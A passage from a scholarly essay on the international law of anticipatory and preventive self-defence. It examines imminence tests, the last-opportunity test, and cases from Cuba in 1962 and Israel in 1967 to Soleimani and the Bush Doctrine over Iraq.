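Dinstein allows force when an attack is "on the verge of beginning", which sounds much like "imminent", so a critic can also say that he has let anticipatory self-defence back in under another name. But he requires the attacker to have done something that would convince "any unbiased observer", such as locking a missile site's radar on to a target in preparation for firing, and he holds that threats alone are never enough. The neighbour in the case of the fuelled missiles has gone part of the way, but an unbiased observer who thought the crews might be running a drill would not yet call the attack inevitable. Someone who reads the Charter more broadly might let the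 defender strike on a strong probability, while Dinstein's test, taken literally, would make it wait for stronger evidence.

The test is harder to use when preparations are ambiguous. Dinstein applies it to a hostile intrusion into a computer network that has not yet hurt anyone or broken anything. He would allow the victim to respond with force if it can plausibly treat the intrusion as the first step of an inevitable armed attack. Spying, which he says is not an armed attack, may look identical at that stage. He would judge the victim by a reasonable interpretation of the information it had at the time, which brings back much of the guesswork that requiring an actual attack was supposed to remove.

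### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed launch sites being built in Cuba for Soviet nuclear missiles. President John F. Kennedy ordered the navy to stop ships carrying offensive weapons to the island. He called this a quarantine, partly because a blockade is traditionally an act of war.

The Kennedy administration based its legal case for the 1962 naval quarantine of Cuba on a resolution of the Organization of American States recommending that its members act, rather than on self-defence under Article 51. The Charter requires the Security Council to authorise enforcement action by regional bodies like this one, and the Soviet Union had a veto there. American lawyers therefore had to argue that a recommended measure was not enforcement action.

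They chose that awkward argument because self-defence looked worse. There had been no armed attack, so the strict reading ruled it out. The wider reading did not help much, because Washington had no evidence that the Soviet Union was about to fire. The ships were also unlike the Japanese fleet, because they were bringing weapons to a base and nobody had ordered an attack. Moscow could also have used a broader theory of self-defence, citing the American nuclear missiles in Turkey.

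The Cuban missile crisis therefore does not help anyone choose between the readings, but it is good evidence against a right of preventive self-defence. The United States faced nuclear missiles about ninety miles from Florida and still preferred a legal basis other than self-defence.

The legal scholar Terry Gill, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), suggests that the quarantine may have been "excusable if not lawful". He argues that a negotiated settlement was virtually impossible when Kennedy acted, and that the force used was no more than the emergency required. His point about restraint is convincing, since Kennedy's advisers had also considered bombing the missile sites. His point about negotiation is weaker because Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, reached a settlement within days, though the quarantine may have helped produce it.

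### Israel, June 1967

Supporters of the wider reading usually cite the Six-Day War. In May 1967 Egypt moved a large army into the Sinai, told United Nations peacekeepers to leave, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. At the end of the month it signed a defence pact with Jordan. On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

Under the strict reading, Israel's 1967 strike on Egypt was illegal unless Egypt had already attacked. Israel argued that closing the straits was an act of war, and it first told the Security Council that Egyptian forces had moved against it that morning. The wider reading justifies the strike if an Egyptian attack was imminent. Dinstein's test would justify it only if Egypt had already committed itself to attacking.

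Lubell reports the American lawyer Thomas Franck's argument that most governments saw Israel as responding to an imminent attack and found this acceptable, but notes that the British scholar Christine Gray reads the events differently. Soviet proposals to condemn Israel failed at the United Nations, but governments had many reasons to vote against them, including Cold War loyalties, and Israel had not clearly based its case on a right to strike first. Gill warns more generally that silence, or an expression of "understanding", is not evidence that states accept a new rule.

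It has also become less certain that Egypt was about to attack in 1967. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff during the war, said in 1968 that he did not believe the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had wanted war. Menachem Begin, who was in the cabinet that approved the strike, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him. Begin still called it a war of self-defence. However, historians have described an Egyptian plan for an air strike in late May, which Nasser called off.

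Rabin's and Begin's remarks are hard to reconcile with Chatham House's view that the strike was lawful, because its own test requires the other side to have decided to attack. Israel could answer that it should be judged by what it reasonably believed on 5 June. That is fair, though American intelligence analysts had concluded in late May that the Egyptian deployment looked defensive. Israel also had a reason to act soon regardless of when Egypt might attack, because it had called up its reserves and could not keep so much of its workforce in uniform for long.

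In the standard example of lawful anticipation, the government that struck first may have wrongly believed an attack was imminent, or it may have acted for other reasons. This suggests that even a well-informed government may have trouble telling an imminent attack from a threatening deployment. The wider reading may still be sound even if its most famous application is doubtful.

### Where states and scholars stand

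Britain has held for decades that states may use force in self-defence against an imminent attack. Its Attorney General told the House of Lords in 2004 that self-defence covers such an attack but not a more remote threat. The same year, a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General described the right to meet an imminent attack as "long established", and the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, endorsed that view in 2005. The principles on self-defence edited by Wilmshurst (2005), which drew on several leading British international lawyers, also hold that the right is not limited to responding to an ongoing attack.

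Many governments disagreed with Annan's statement on imminent attacks. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has more than a hundred members, most of them developing countries, answered in 2005 that Article 51 is restrictive and that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it. World leaders meeting at the United Nations that September did not adopt Annan's statement.

Governments do not always argue in line with these declared positions. After Russia and Georgia fought in 2008, Georgia told an international inquiry that Russia had no right of self-defence because Georgia had not been about to attack. Russia alleged, as part of its case, that Georgia was about to attack Abkhazia, a breakaway region. Both governments argued as if imminence mattered. The wider reading explains this more easily, although a lawyer may argue under a standard without conceding that it is correct.

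Lubell finds it hard to identify a majority view among scholars, but sees growing support for a right to use force first only when an attack is imminent. Gill, writing eleven years later, reports broad agreement that a state may act on clear evidence of an attack in the reasonably near future. Naderi (2025), in *Weapons of Legal Justification*, defends the strict reading and thinks such agreement is partly illusory. He argues that scholarship and military manuals from a limited group of Western states have created a "self-referential cycle".

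He has a point, because a consensus among professors in a few countries does not make customary law, and calling the wider reading settled law would be an exaggeration. I still think it is the more defensible rule for an attack like the one in the fuelled missiles case, provided that the evidence is strong and "imminent" keeps a narrow meaning. Annan's panel evidently wanted the meaning to stay narrow. Its example of a non-imminent threat was a state acquiring the capability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent, which fairly describes the case of the closing site.

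## Imminence as the last chance to act

Annan's panel measured imminence by how soon an attack would come. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, a few governments and many lawyers have argued for measuring it instead by how long the defender has left to prevent the attack.

### Why time alone no longer seemed enough

Michael Schmitt acknowledges in *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025) that a time-based rule, which made states wait until just before an attack, gave diplomacy the longest possible chance to work. Schmitt, an American professor of international law, has defended the last-chance test for more than twenty years. He thinks the time-based rule became inadequate once an enemy could launch a devastating attack without warning. A state waiting for the moment just before such an attack might never learn that it had come.

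Lubell points out that terrorism and weapons of mass destruction strain the imminence standard in different ways. A government may not know when or where a terrorist attack will come, or even who will carry it out. With nuclear weapons, it may know exactly whom it fears, but a city could be destroyed if it waits too long to act.

Suppose a group has decided to bomb a capital at some point this year, and its only bomb-maker is staying at an isolated farmhouse in a country with no working police. Tomorrow he will move to a crowded town, where nobody expects to find him again. The attack may be ten months away, but tonight is the last chance to prevent it. Under a rule based only on the date of the attack, the defender would have to let him go.

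The International Court of Justice used "imminent" in something like this wider sense in its 1997 ruling on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. It said that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. Lubell warns against applying this to self-defence. Scientists can study what a dam will do to a river, but a forecast of war depends on the decisions of a hostile government, which may change its mind.

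### The Chatham House and Bethlehem principles

The Chatham House Principles, which Elizabeth Wilmshurst edited in 2005, made imminence depend on the nature of the threat and on whether the defender can still deal with it effectively. Nicholas Tsagourias, a British-based law professor, quotes the factors in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025). They include the gravity of the threatened attack, the defender's geography and the other side's record of past attacks. Another factor is capability, where the principles distinguish an enemy that possesses weapons of mass destruction from one that has only materials or parts. The factors also include the risk of misjudging the danger, so a grave threat does not automatically favour striking.

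In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published sixteen principles on self-defence against armed groups, which he had discussed with officials from several governments. His Principle 8 judges imminence by "all relevant circumstances", including:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern of armed activity;
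- the likely scale of the attack, and the harm it would do if nobody stopped it;
- the likelihood of later opportunities to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

The last factor covers the closing opportunity. In the case of the bomb-maker, acting tonight is favoured because a later strike would be harder to arrange and would probably kill his new neighbours. Principle 8 also allows a state to find an attack imminent without specific evidence of where it will happen or what form it will take, if the finding has "a reasonable and objective basis". Bethlehem did not say how much weight each factor carries, so two lawyers applying his list in good faith could disagree about whether an attack that is very likely but a year away is imminent.

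The United States adopted these factors in April 2016 through Brian Egan, the State Department's Legal Adviser, and Britain and Australia followed through their attorneys general in January and April 2017. Egan repeated Bethlehem's point about missing evidence almost word for word. The British Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, added that a government will not always know when an attack will come. He was speaking of groups with a "proven track record" of attacks, but O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, still finds the addition troubling. A government that cannot say when an attack will come will struggle to show that it has reached its last chance to stop it.

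Wright and his Australian counterpart also expressly ruled out force against remote threats that have not materialised. Egan did not expressly rule it out, but he spoke only of actual and imminent attacks. All three governments had terrorist groups in mind, and O'Meara thinks it is unclear whether they would apply the same factors to threats from another state.

### The test and the closing site

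The last-chance test is more exact than a list of factors. In February 2022, in Articles of War's *Russia’s “Special Military Operation” and the (Claimed) Right of Self-Defense*, Schmitt set out three conditions for using force before an attack:

- **Capability:** the adversary is able to mount an armed attack.
- **Decision:** the adversary has decided to launch one.
- **Closing opportunity:** the defender must act now or lose its chance to defend itself effectively.

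If any of the three is missing, Schmitt classes the force as preventive and unlawful. He rejected Russia's plea of self-defence because NATO had not decided to attack Russia. An earlier formulation, which he quotes, requires the adversary to have "irrevocably committed itself to attack". This is stricter than ordinary imminence in one respect. In the case of the fuelled missiles, a defender who thinks a launch eighty per cent likely can say that the feared attack is hours away, but not that the neighbour has irrevocably committed itself.

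The test can also be applied to the closing site, the nuclear weapons plant that bombs will no longer reach in a month, if the defender also has a reliable recording of the hostile leaders agreeing to fire the plant's first weapon at the defender's capital. The recording shows that they have decided to attack, and the defender will lose its chance to bomb the plant once the tunnel is finished. But the plant has not produced a weapon, so the hostile state still lacks the capability to carry out the attack, and the strike would be preventive by Schmitt's 2022 wording. In 2025, writing about Israel's attack on Iran, Schmitt thought it "not unreasonable" to treat the likely acquisition of a weapon in the near term as capability, especially if the enemy could then put it out of reach. With that adjustment, the strike passes the test. This result is hard to object to, since the defender knows of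 a planned nuclear attack and may be able to stop it only now.

Without the recording, as in the original case, there is no known plan to use a weapon, and the test, read strictly, forbids the strike. But the defender may answer that it can infer a decision to use the weapon, because the hostile leaders have threatened it for years and are now building the means to carry out their threats. Schmitt accepts roughly this kind of inference, arguing that if nobody can tell whether leaders mean their threats, the side making them should bear the risk of a mistake. That seems fair to the leaders but is less fair to the people who live near the plant.

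The last-chance test permits preventive force if old threats are accepted in place of a decision to attack and a building site in place of capability. The only condition left is that the opportunity to act is closing, so the defender can bomb a factory because it may be unable to bomb it later. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Israel’s Rising Lion* (2025), the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan classes force as preventive unless there is proof of a specific and irrevocable intention to attack.

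The defender also has to say what it is losing the chance to do. Lubell asks whether the last opportunity is the last chance to stop an enemy from acquiring a weapon, to stop a planned attack, or simply to destroy the weapons while that is physically possible. In a month the defender will lose its chance to destroy the plant. It may still have chances to stop an attack, because a finished weapon has to leave the mountain before it can reach a target. Those chances might be poor, but they matter because Schmitt's third condition concerns the defender's ability to protect itself, which might outlast its ability to bomb the plant.

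### Three jobs that imminence does

Requiring an attack to be close in time makes the prediction more reliable, because little can change in a few hours. Suppose a hostile government fully intends to attack, but each month there is a 5 per cent chance that a coup, a settlement or a technical failure ends the plan. The plan has a 95 per cent chance of surviving one month, but only about a 16 per cent chance of surviving three years (0.95^36). The defender's last opportunity to act can come at any point in those three years, including the beginning, when the forecast is least reliable. Schmitt's requirement that the decision to attack be irrevocable is meant to guard against acting on such a forecast, but few decisions about a war three years away are irrevocable.

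The closeness of an attack also **shows that alternatives have run out**. If missiles will launch within the hour, there is no time to try sanctions. At the closing site, the defender has a month to publish its evidence, offer terms and go to the Security Council. Bombing will stop working when the tunnel is finished at the end of that month, but negotiators might still persuade the hostile state to open the plant to inspectors. Schmitt's test covers this in principle, because it requires the defender to exhaust other remedies, but a government that is about to lose its military option has a strong motive to decide that the talks have failed.

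Finally, other governments can often check whether an attack is close, because they can see an army massing at a border or crews fuelling missiles. The last-chance test requires them to find out what a foreign leadership has decided in private and when the defender's weapons will no longer be able to reach the target, which the defender will probably keep secret. The International Court of Justice has held that the test of necessity is "strict and objective" and leaves a state no "measure of discretion". A court would have difficulty applying that standard to facts that only one side knows.

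Visible preparation for an attack, the older measure of imminence, can also fail. Egypt's troops in Sinai were visible in 1967, but historians still disagree about what they were there to do. A terrorist cell may show nothing at all before it strikes, so the older measure is least useful against the danger that made lawyers reconsider the imminence standard.

Lubell suggests a compromise for weapons of mass destruction. A government that would normally want to be, say, 95 per cent sure of an attack might act when it is 80 per cent sure, and against an attack slightly further off. He would still require a specific attack in the reasonably foreseeable future, which gives outsiders something to check and limits how far ahead anyone has to predict. His compromise would not cover the closing site without the recording, because at that point there is no specific attack to be 80 per cent sure of.

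### O'Meara's case for retiring the word

O'Meara argues that the three governments now use imminence as a substitute for necessity. On the British account, an attack is imminent if the defender must act now, before its last clear opportunity disappears, and has no effective alternative to force. But necessity already requires that there be no effective alternative. If negotiations could still prevent the attack, then on this account the attack is not imminent and force is not necessary. Since one inquiry settles both questions, O'Meara suggests that lawyers could stop describing attacks as imminent and ask only whether force is necessary.

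Lubell treats imminence and necessity as separate requirements. An attack may be an hour away and force still unnecessary, for instance because the Security Council has already mobilised to stop it. O'Meara has to say that such an attack is not truly imminent. That is an odd way to describe missiles due to launch within the hour, and it supports his own suggestion that the word "imminent" is no longer useful.

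O'Meara does not think that this loosens the law much, because necessity is a demanding requirement. His main example is Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981. Israel told the Security Council that it had to strike before the reactor went "hot", which was in effect a last-chance argument. The Council unanimously condemned the attack. Britain said that Israel had faced no "instant or overwhelming necessity", and the United States based its criticism on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. O'Meara reads the debate as showing that some governments drew little distinction between imminence and necessity. The debate also shows that a closing opportunity did not persuade them when peaceful options remained.

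O'Meara's reassurance depends on a further condition, that the defender must have "positively identified" a future armed attack. He says this condition rules out force against latent threats, however grave. It would therefore protect the closing site if there were no recording. Necessity alone might not protect the site, since Oakley also treats necessity as the real test and might allow a strike on it. Lawyers who follow O'Meara's advice to drop the word "imminent" would need to keep his condition, because it rules out many of the strikes that the word used to rule out.

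### Whether the test is law, and whether it should be

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, rejects the test on both counts in *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025). He finds at most four governments in favour of it: the United States, Britain, Australia and probably Israel. He contrasts them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose ministers reaffirmed their strict reading of Article 51 in 2019.

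Tsagourias argues that lawyers should not dismiss the views of three governments merely because others have not stated theirs. Heller replies that a handful of states cannot change customary law unless the rest acquiesce, and that most of the rest have stated their opposition.

Heller is right that the test is not law, but his count is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The Movement's statement rules out all force before an attack, so it is equally evidence against the ordinary right to respond to an imminent one. Some of its members have nevertheless relied on that right. O'Meara notes that India cited an "imminent danger" when it bombed a training camp in Pakistan in 2019, and that Iran and South Africa have also recognised a right to respond to imminent attacks or threats. The members may therefore be more flexible than their joint declarations suggest. But O'Meara does not report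 any of the three saying that a state may act against a more distant attack because its opportunity to stop it is closing, and he also doubts that the broader idea of imminence is currently customary law.

Heller also argues that the test would lead to honest mistakes about an adversary's intentions and make dishonest excuses easier. He illustrates the second danger with Schmitt's change of position on capability between 2022 and 2025. He asks whether "soon" means a week, a month or a year if it is enough that the enemy will probably acquire a weapon soon. He also asks how well protected a site must be, and whether a state with weak bombs may strike earlier than one with powerful bunker-busters. The question about bombs is particularly awkward for the test, because two neighbours could face the same danger from the closing site on the same day, but only the one with the weaker bombs would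 have a right to attack.

Schmitt has a serious reason for relaxing the condition. A state that has the parts can assemble a nuclear weapon quickly and in secret, so a defender that waits for proof of a finished weapon may get that proof too late. Tsagourias adds that a nuclear strike may leave a state unable to defend itself. Heller partly agrees, and thinks there is a strong case that requiring an attack in progress is too restrictive in an age of hypersonic missiles. But a right to stop a nuclear attack that is about to happen would answer that concern. The prospect of catastrophe is a good reason to let a state act before it is hit, but a much weaker reason to let it strike before anyone has planned an attack.

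Gill, writing for the Lieber Institute, warns that self-defence becomes "virtually synonymous with preventive war" if the law stops requiring that an attack be reasonably near. O'Meara replies that the further off an attack is, the more evidence a defender needs that it will happen and that nothing else would prevent it. This is true, but this requirement restrains a government only if somebody examines the evidence. O'Meara concedes that few such cases reach the International Court of Justice, that governments keep much of their intelligence secret, and that a successful strike removes the best proof that the attack was coming.

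### "Imminent" in official use, and the killing of Qassem Soleimani

Governments had been using "imminent" more broadly for years before 2020. In 2011 the US Justice Department considered when the government could kill an American citizen who had become a senior al-Qaeda leader abroad. It concluded that an "imminent" threat did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future, and it described al-Qaeda's leaders as continually planning attacks. In 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen, in Syria. Britain told the Security Council that he had been planning and directing "imminent" attacks. The prime minister, David Cameron, said there was clear evidence, but the government did not produce it.

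A group that never stops plotting can always be said to pose an imminent threat. The legal scholar Marc Weller called this "permanent imminence". O'Meara, who has some sympathy for a flexible standard, thinks the idea stretches both imminence and necessity too far.

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals, in Baghdad. President Donald Trump's administration at first justified the strike mainly as self-defence against an imminent attack. The Defense Department said Soleimani had been "actively developing plans" to attack American diplomats and troops in Iraq and across the region. Trump later said the targets were four American embassies, but his defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he had seen no evidence of that.

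The strike fits the last-chance test poorly. Iran could certainly attack Americans in the region, but "developing plans" falls short of deciding to carry them out, since armed forces make many plans that they never use. To show that this was its last chance to act, the administration would have needed evidence that killing one general would stop the attacks, and that neither a later strike nor better protection for the embassies would be enough. O'Meara finds that the administration provided little evidence of an imminent attack and that its rationale shifted over time.

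An attack may still have been coming. Tsagourias argues that governments often cannot reveal their intelligence, and that incomplete disclosure does not justify dismissing a claim automatically. But secrecy does not explain why the president and his defence secretary disagreed in public about the targets. At the Security Council six days after the strike, South Africa accepted that states may respond to imminent threats, but said that such threats must be "credible, real and objectively verifiable". The administration had not released enough information for outsiders to verify this threat.

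## The Bush Doctrine and gathering threats

The last-chance test, at least in Schmitt's stricter wording, rules out force against a state that has not decided to attack anyone. In 2002 President George W. Bush's administration claimed a right to use force earlier, while a hostile state was still acquiring the means to attack. Commentators called this the Bush Doctrine. Its main texts are Bush's speech at the US Military Academy at West Point on 1 June 2002 and the National Security Strategy that the White House published that September.

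### The argument of 2002

In his *Graduation Speech at West Point* (2002), Bush told the cadets that enemies had once needed great armies to endanger the United States, but that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had required a few dozen men and a few hundred thousand dollars, less than the price of one tank. He said the Cold War strategies of deterrence and containment still applied "in some cases". But he argued that threats of massive retaliation meant nothing to terrorists "with no nation or citizens to defend", and that containment could not stop a dictator from secretly giving them a weapon.

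The White House set out the argument at more length in the fifth chapter of the strategy, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*. It has four steps:

1. The United States cannot rely on deterring terrorists or "rogue states", meaning brutal, treaty-breaking governments that sponsor terrorism and seek weapons of mass destruction.
2. Such enemies can hide these weapons, deliver them covertly and use them without warning.
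3. Lawyers used to look for imminence in the visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces. Hidden weapons give no such sign, so governments must "adapt the concept of imminent threat".
4. The greater the threat, the riskier it is to do nothing, and the stronger the case for acting early, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack.

Adapting the imminence standard to hidden weapons could be a modest change. If terrorists have a bomb in a lorry and mean to set it off this week, the attack is imminent even if satellites can't detect the bomb. A lawyer might accept other evidence, such as an intercepted call. Acting despite uncertainty about the timing of an attack can be a much bigger change, because the attack may be years away and nobody may have started preparing it.

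The claim about deterrence fits terrorists better than governments. A state has little to threaten when its enemies hold no territory and want to die for their cause, but dictators have a country to lose and usually want to stay alive. *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* (Steinberg, O'Hanlon and Rice, 2002), a Brookings Institution policy brief, quotes a 2000 article by Condoleezza Rice, who became Bush's National Security Advisor a year later. She wrote that if rogue states acquired weapons of mass destruction, the weapons would be "unusable" because any attempt to use them would bring "national obliteration".

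The Brookings brief applies the same reasoning to Iraq. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990, after Washington had been unclear about its commitment to Kuwait. Once the Gulf War made that commitment clear, he did not attack an American ally in the region again. Steinberg and colleagues still saw a good case for keeping nuclear weapons from him, because he might seize disputed oil fields and expect the weapons to keep American troops away. The White House also worried about this kind of blackmail. The worry is serious, but it concerns a ruler who calculates risks, and deterrence can influence such a ruler.

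### What "preemption" meant in the strategy

In its September 2002 National Security Strategy, the White House said that the United States would "act preemptively" to "forestall or prevent" hostile acts, and that it could not "remain idle while dangers gather". In a covering letter, Bush promised to act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". At West Point he had spoken of confronting the worst threats "before they emerge". A threat that has not emerged cannot be an imminent attack, so these phrases describe prevention, which is how Steinberg and colleagues read the strategy. *Self-Defense in an Imperfect World* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2003) found the strategy more conventional than the speech, in which Bush had seemed to treat mere possession of weapons of mass destruction as grounds for war.

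Keeping the term "preemption" had a legal advantage, because many governments and lawyers already accepted force against an imminent attack. The White House could write that international law had recognised such force "for centuries", a claim it could not have made about preventive war.

A week after the strategy appeared, Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, asked his staff whether there was "some legal answer" to how preemption, preventive self-defence and anticipatory self-defence differed. William Haynes, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, replied in *Legal Distinction Between Preemption, Preventive Self-Defense, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2002) that international law recognised no difference, because all three terms referred to force against an imminent threat. He noted that the Pentagon's own dictionary did separate preemptive attack from preventive war, which it defined as a war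 begun in the belief that conflict is inevitable though not imminent.

If Haynes was right, preventive war in the dictionary's sense had no legal basis. He left room for early action by loosening the meaning of "imminent". On his reading of the strategy, a threat need not be as imminent if an attack has become more likely and would do more harm. Imminence then stops being a separate requirement, since enough probability and harm can make up for an attack being further off.

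Haynes had already suggested a test in August 2002. A state could use anticipatory force if it:

- reasonably believes that it will be the subject of an attack by terrorists or with weapons of mass destruction;
- has tried non-military remedies without success;
- waits until further delay would "unreasonably increase the chances of significant harm";
- uses force in proportion to the threat.

The condition about delay resembles the last-chance test but is easier to meet, because the defender may still have other chances to act. It could cover the closing site, and perhaps the laboratories of the five-year bomb if they become harder to destroy each year. The requirement of a reasonable belief excludes more cases, including the five-year bomb, because an honest analyst can say that the hostile state might attack one day but can hardly say that it will.

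Haynes's precedents give little support for loosening the imminence standard. He listed the Cuban missile crisis as an example of self-defence, although Kennedy's lawyers had chosen another legal basis. He also cited the Nuremberg tribunal, which had quoted Webster's formula to reject Germany's plea of self-defence.

### The limits the administration accepted

The White House said that it would not use force against every emerging threat. It promised to weigh the consequences of its actions, consult allies, improve its intelligence and use force only against "a specific threat". Condoleezza Rice (2002) gave more exact conditions in a lecture in New York on 1 October, *Dr. Condoleezza Rice Discusses President's National Security Strategy*. She said that the number of cases would "always be small". The threat had to be very grave, the United States had to exhaust other means first, including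 diplomacy, and the risks of waiting had to "far outweigh the risks of action".

The strategy's main limit on other governments was that they should not use preemption "as a pretext for aggression". This does not restrain a government that sincerely fears its neighbour. Rice said that the doctrine gave no country, including the United States, a green light to strike before exhausting other means. Steinberg and colleagues nevertheless complained that Washington was claiming a right it denied to others, and they feared that other governments would claim it anyway.

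State Department lawyers took a narrower view than the one in the speeches. William Taft, the department's Legal Adviser, and Todd Buchwald, one of its lawyers, wrote in *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law* (2003) that a state may not strike another merely because the other "might someday develop an ability and desire to attack it". They thought few people would object if a state already at war bombed its enemy's programme to develop new weapons, and that cases between these two extremes depended on the facts. They also wrote that preemptive self-defence is "the right of each state" and needs no action by the Security Council, so they claimed no special legal right for the United States.

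Whether a state may strike to stop the five-year bomb therefore depends on which official's standard applies. Bush's promise to confront threats before they emerge would cover a strike on the laboratories. Rice's conditions would rule it out while inspections and sanctions still had years to work. Taft and Buchwald would also rule it out, unless the defender could point to more than a possible future weapon and possible future hostile intent.

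Steinberg and colleagues criticised the White House for failing to distinguish between eliminating dangerous weapons and overthrowing a dangerous government. How much force is proportionate depends heavily on that distinction. Invading a country to remove its rulers requires far more force than bombing a laboratory, and it may also lead those rulers to use the weapons the invader fears, since they have little to lose.

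### The legal case for invading Iraq

The United States, Britain and Australia invaded Iraq in March 2003. Bush's critics and supporters saw the invasion as the doctrine's first major application, but Washington's formal legal case rested on three Security Council resolutions. Resolution 678 authorised force against Iraq in 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait. In 1991, Resolution 687 made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. In November 2002, Resolution 1441 found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply.

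John Negroponte, the American ambassador to the United Nations, argued in *Letter dated 20 March 2003 from the Permanent Representative* (2003) that Iraq had wasted its final opportunity, that a material breach removed the basis of the ceasefire, and that the 1990 authorisation therefore applied again. He called the invasion necessary to defend the United States from the threat posed by Iraq, but he did not cite Article 51 or mention preemption.

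This "revival" argument had some precedent. American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraq in January 1993 after breaches of the ceasefire, and the UN Secretary-General said they had a mandate from the Council. Taft and Buchwald point out that France supported this reasoning then but opposed the invasion ten years later. Still, limited air strikes are poor evidence that the Council had also agreed in advance to the conquest of Iraq.

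It was also unclear who could decide that Iraq had missed its final chance to comply. Resolution 1441 required the Council to meet and "consider the situation" if Iraq did not comply. The Americans concluded that a discussion was enough, because France and Russia had tried and failed to insert a requirement for another decision. The British Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, examined the question in *Iraq: Resolution 1441*, his secret advice to Prime Minister Tony Blair of 7 March 2003. He found the text ambiguous and had "very little hard evidence" of what other governments thought they were voting for.

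Goldsmith also recorded a deeper disagreement over who could find a breach serious enough to end the ceasefire. Britain held that only the Council could, while the United States regarded a breach as an objective fact that any member state could assess. Goldsmith knew of no other state that shared the American view. Washington sought a further resolution but failed to get one. When the invasion began, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Cites 1991 U.N. Cease-Fire Resolution as the Legal Basis* reported that many countries and some international lawyers disputed the American case.

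The administration kept self-defence as a fallback legal argument for using force against Iraq. On 20 March Taft (2003), in *Bush Has Legal Authority to Use Force in Iraq, Adviser Says*, explained the resolutions to a meeting of American attorneys general, then added in one sentence that the president could "of course" always use force in self-defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and the Preemptive Use of Force Against Iraq*, Bush had claimed more directly that the nature of the Iraqi threat also gave the United States a right to act under Article 51.

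The invasion of Iraq is a weak precedent for the doctrine because the United States formally claimed that the Security Council had already authorized it. Britain, its closest ally, also rejected the doctrine as a legal basis for war. Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, accepted that the meaning of imminence could vary with the circumstances, for instance if the threat was nuclear, but insisted on "some degree" of it. He told Blair that international law recognized no broader right to preempt future danger.

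### Later American strategies

Bush kept the doctrine after inspectors had failed to find the Iraqi weapons. He wrote in the March 2006 National Security Strategy that the place of preemption in American policy "remains the same", as CBS News' *Bush Reaffirms Strike-First Policy* reported. His National Security Advisor, Stephen Hadley, conceded that the country needed better intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2006) described using force before an attack as an application of "long-standing principles of self defense". *Pre-emptive War and US Foreign Policy*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, describes the new strategy as a slightly more refined document that "further institutionalizes" preemption.

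The section on the use of force in President Barack Obama's May 2010 strategy did not mention preemptive attacks, but RFE/RL and Eurodialogue's *New US Strategy Focuses on Managing Threats* both observed that the strategy did not rule out striking first. Obama promised to exhaust other options "whenever we can" and to weigh the risks of action against those of inaction. Condoleezza Rice had described a similar standard in 2002, but hers was stricter in one respect because it required the risks of waiting to be far greater than the risks of acting.

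Another part of the doctrine survived in legal language. In 2016, Brian Egan set out the State Department's view of imminence. Like the White House in 2002, he did not require specific evidence of where an attack would come, but he did not claim a right to disarm hostile states.

Steinberg (2005), in *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy*, argues that only the formal doctrine was new in 2002, because American governments had used preventive force before. He and his Brookings colleagues had earlier cited the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba and the 1983 invasion of Grenada as examples. This is a fair historical correction, but Washington tried to hide its part in the Bay of Pigs and gave other legal grounds for invading Grenada, so neither operation did much to establish a legal right to use preventive force.

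### The missing threshold

Lawyers objected that the doctrine set no limit on how early a government could act. It allowed earlier action as the possible harm grew, but the White House did not say when a danger was too remote to justify force. Even a small chance of catastrophe could therefore make almost any delay look too risky.

The Cold War shows how much this reasoning could permit. The United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear missiles that could arrive with very little warning. In advice that later leaked, lawyers at the FCO, Britain's foreign ministry, noted that nobody had thought this justified preemptive action. Neither possessing the weapons, even at times of high tension, nor trying to obtain them was enough. If possession had been enough, each superpower would have had a standing legal case for attacking the other.

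Taft and Buchwald offer the best defence of the doctrine. They think it is a mistake to support or oppose preemption "in the abstract", because the lawfulness of force depends on the particular events that made it necessary. The law has never defined necessity by a fixed number of days, and courts regularly apply open standards. Rice's conditions also exclude some real cases. Her requirement that other means be exhausted first would, for now, rule out attacking laboratories that are five years from producing a bomb.

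That protection would weaken with time, though. As negotiations fail and sanctions lose their effect, a strike becomes easier to justify under her conditions, even if the hostile government is no closer to planning an attack. A rule that requires an identified attack avoids this problem.

### Each state as its own judge

The German lawyer Dietrich Murswiek concludes in *The American Strategy of Preemptive War and International Law* that preemptive war without the UN Security Council's authorisation violates international law. Much of the concern about such wars is that the government that feels threatened also decides whether the threat is real. It has reasons to overestimate a rival, and the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say in the decision.

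A defender of the doctrine can reply that self-defence always begins with a state's own decision. A country under attack fights without waiting for a court, reports to the Security Council and answers for its decision later, and a state that strikes first could do the same. This reply has some force, and it would be unfair to criticise preemption for a feature that all self-defence shares.

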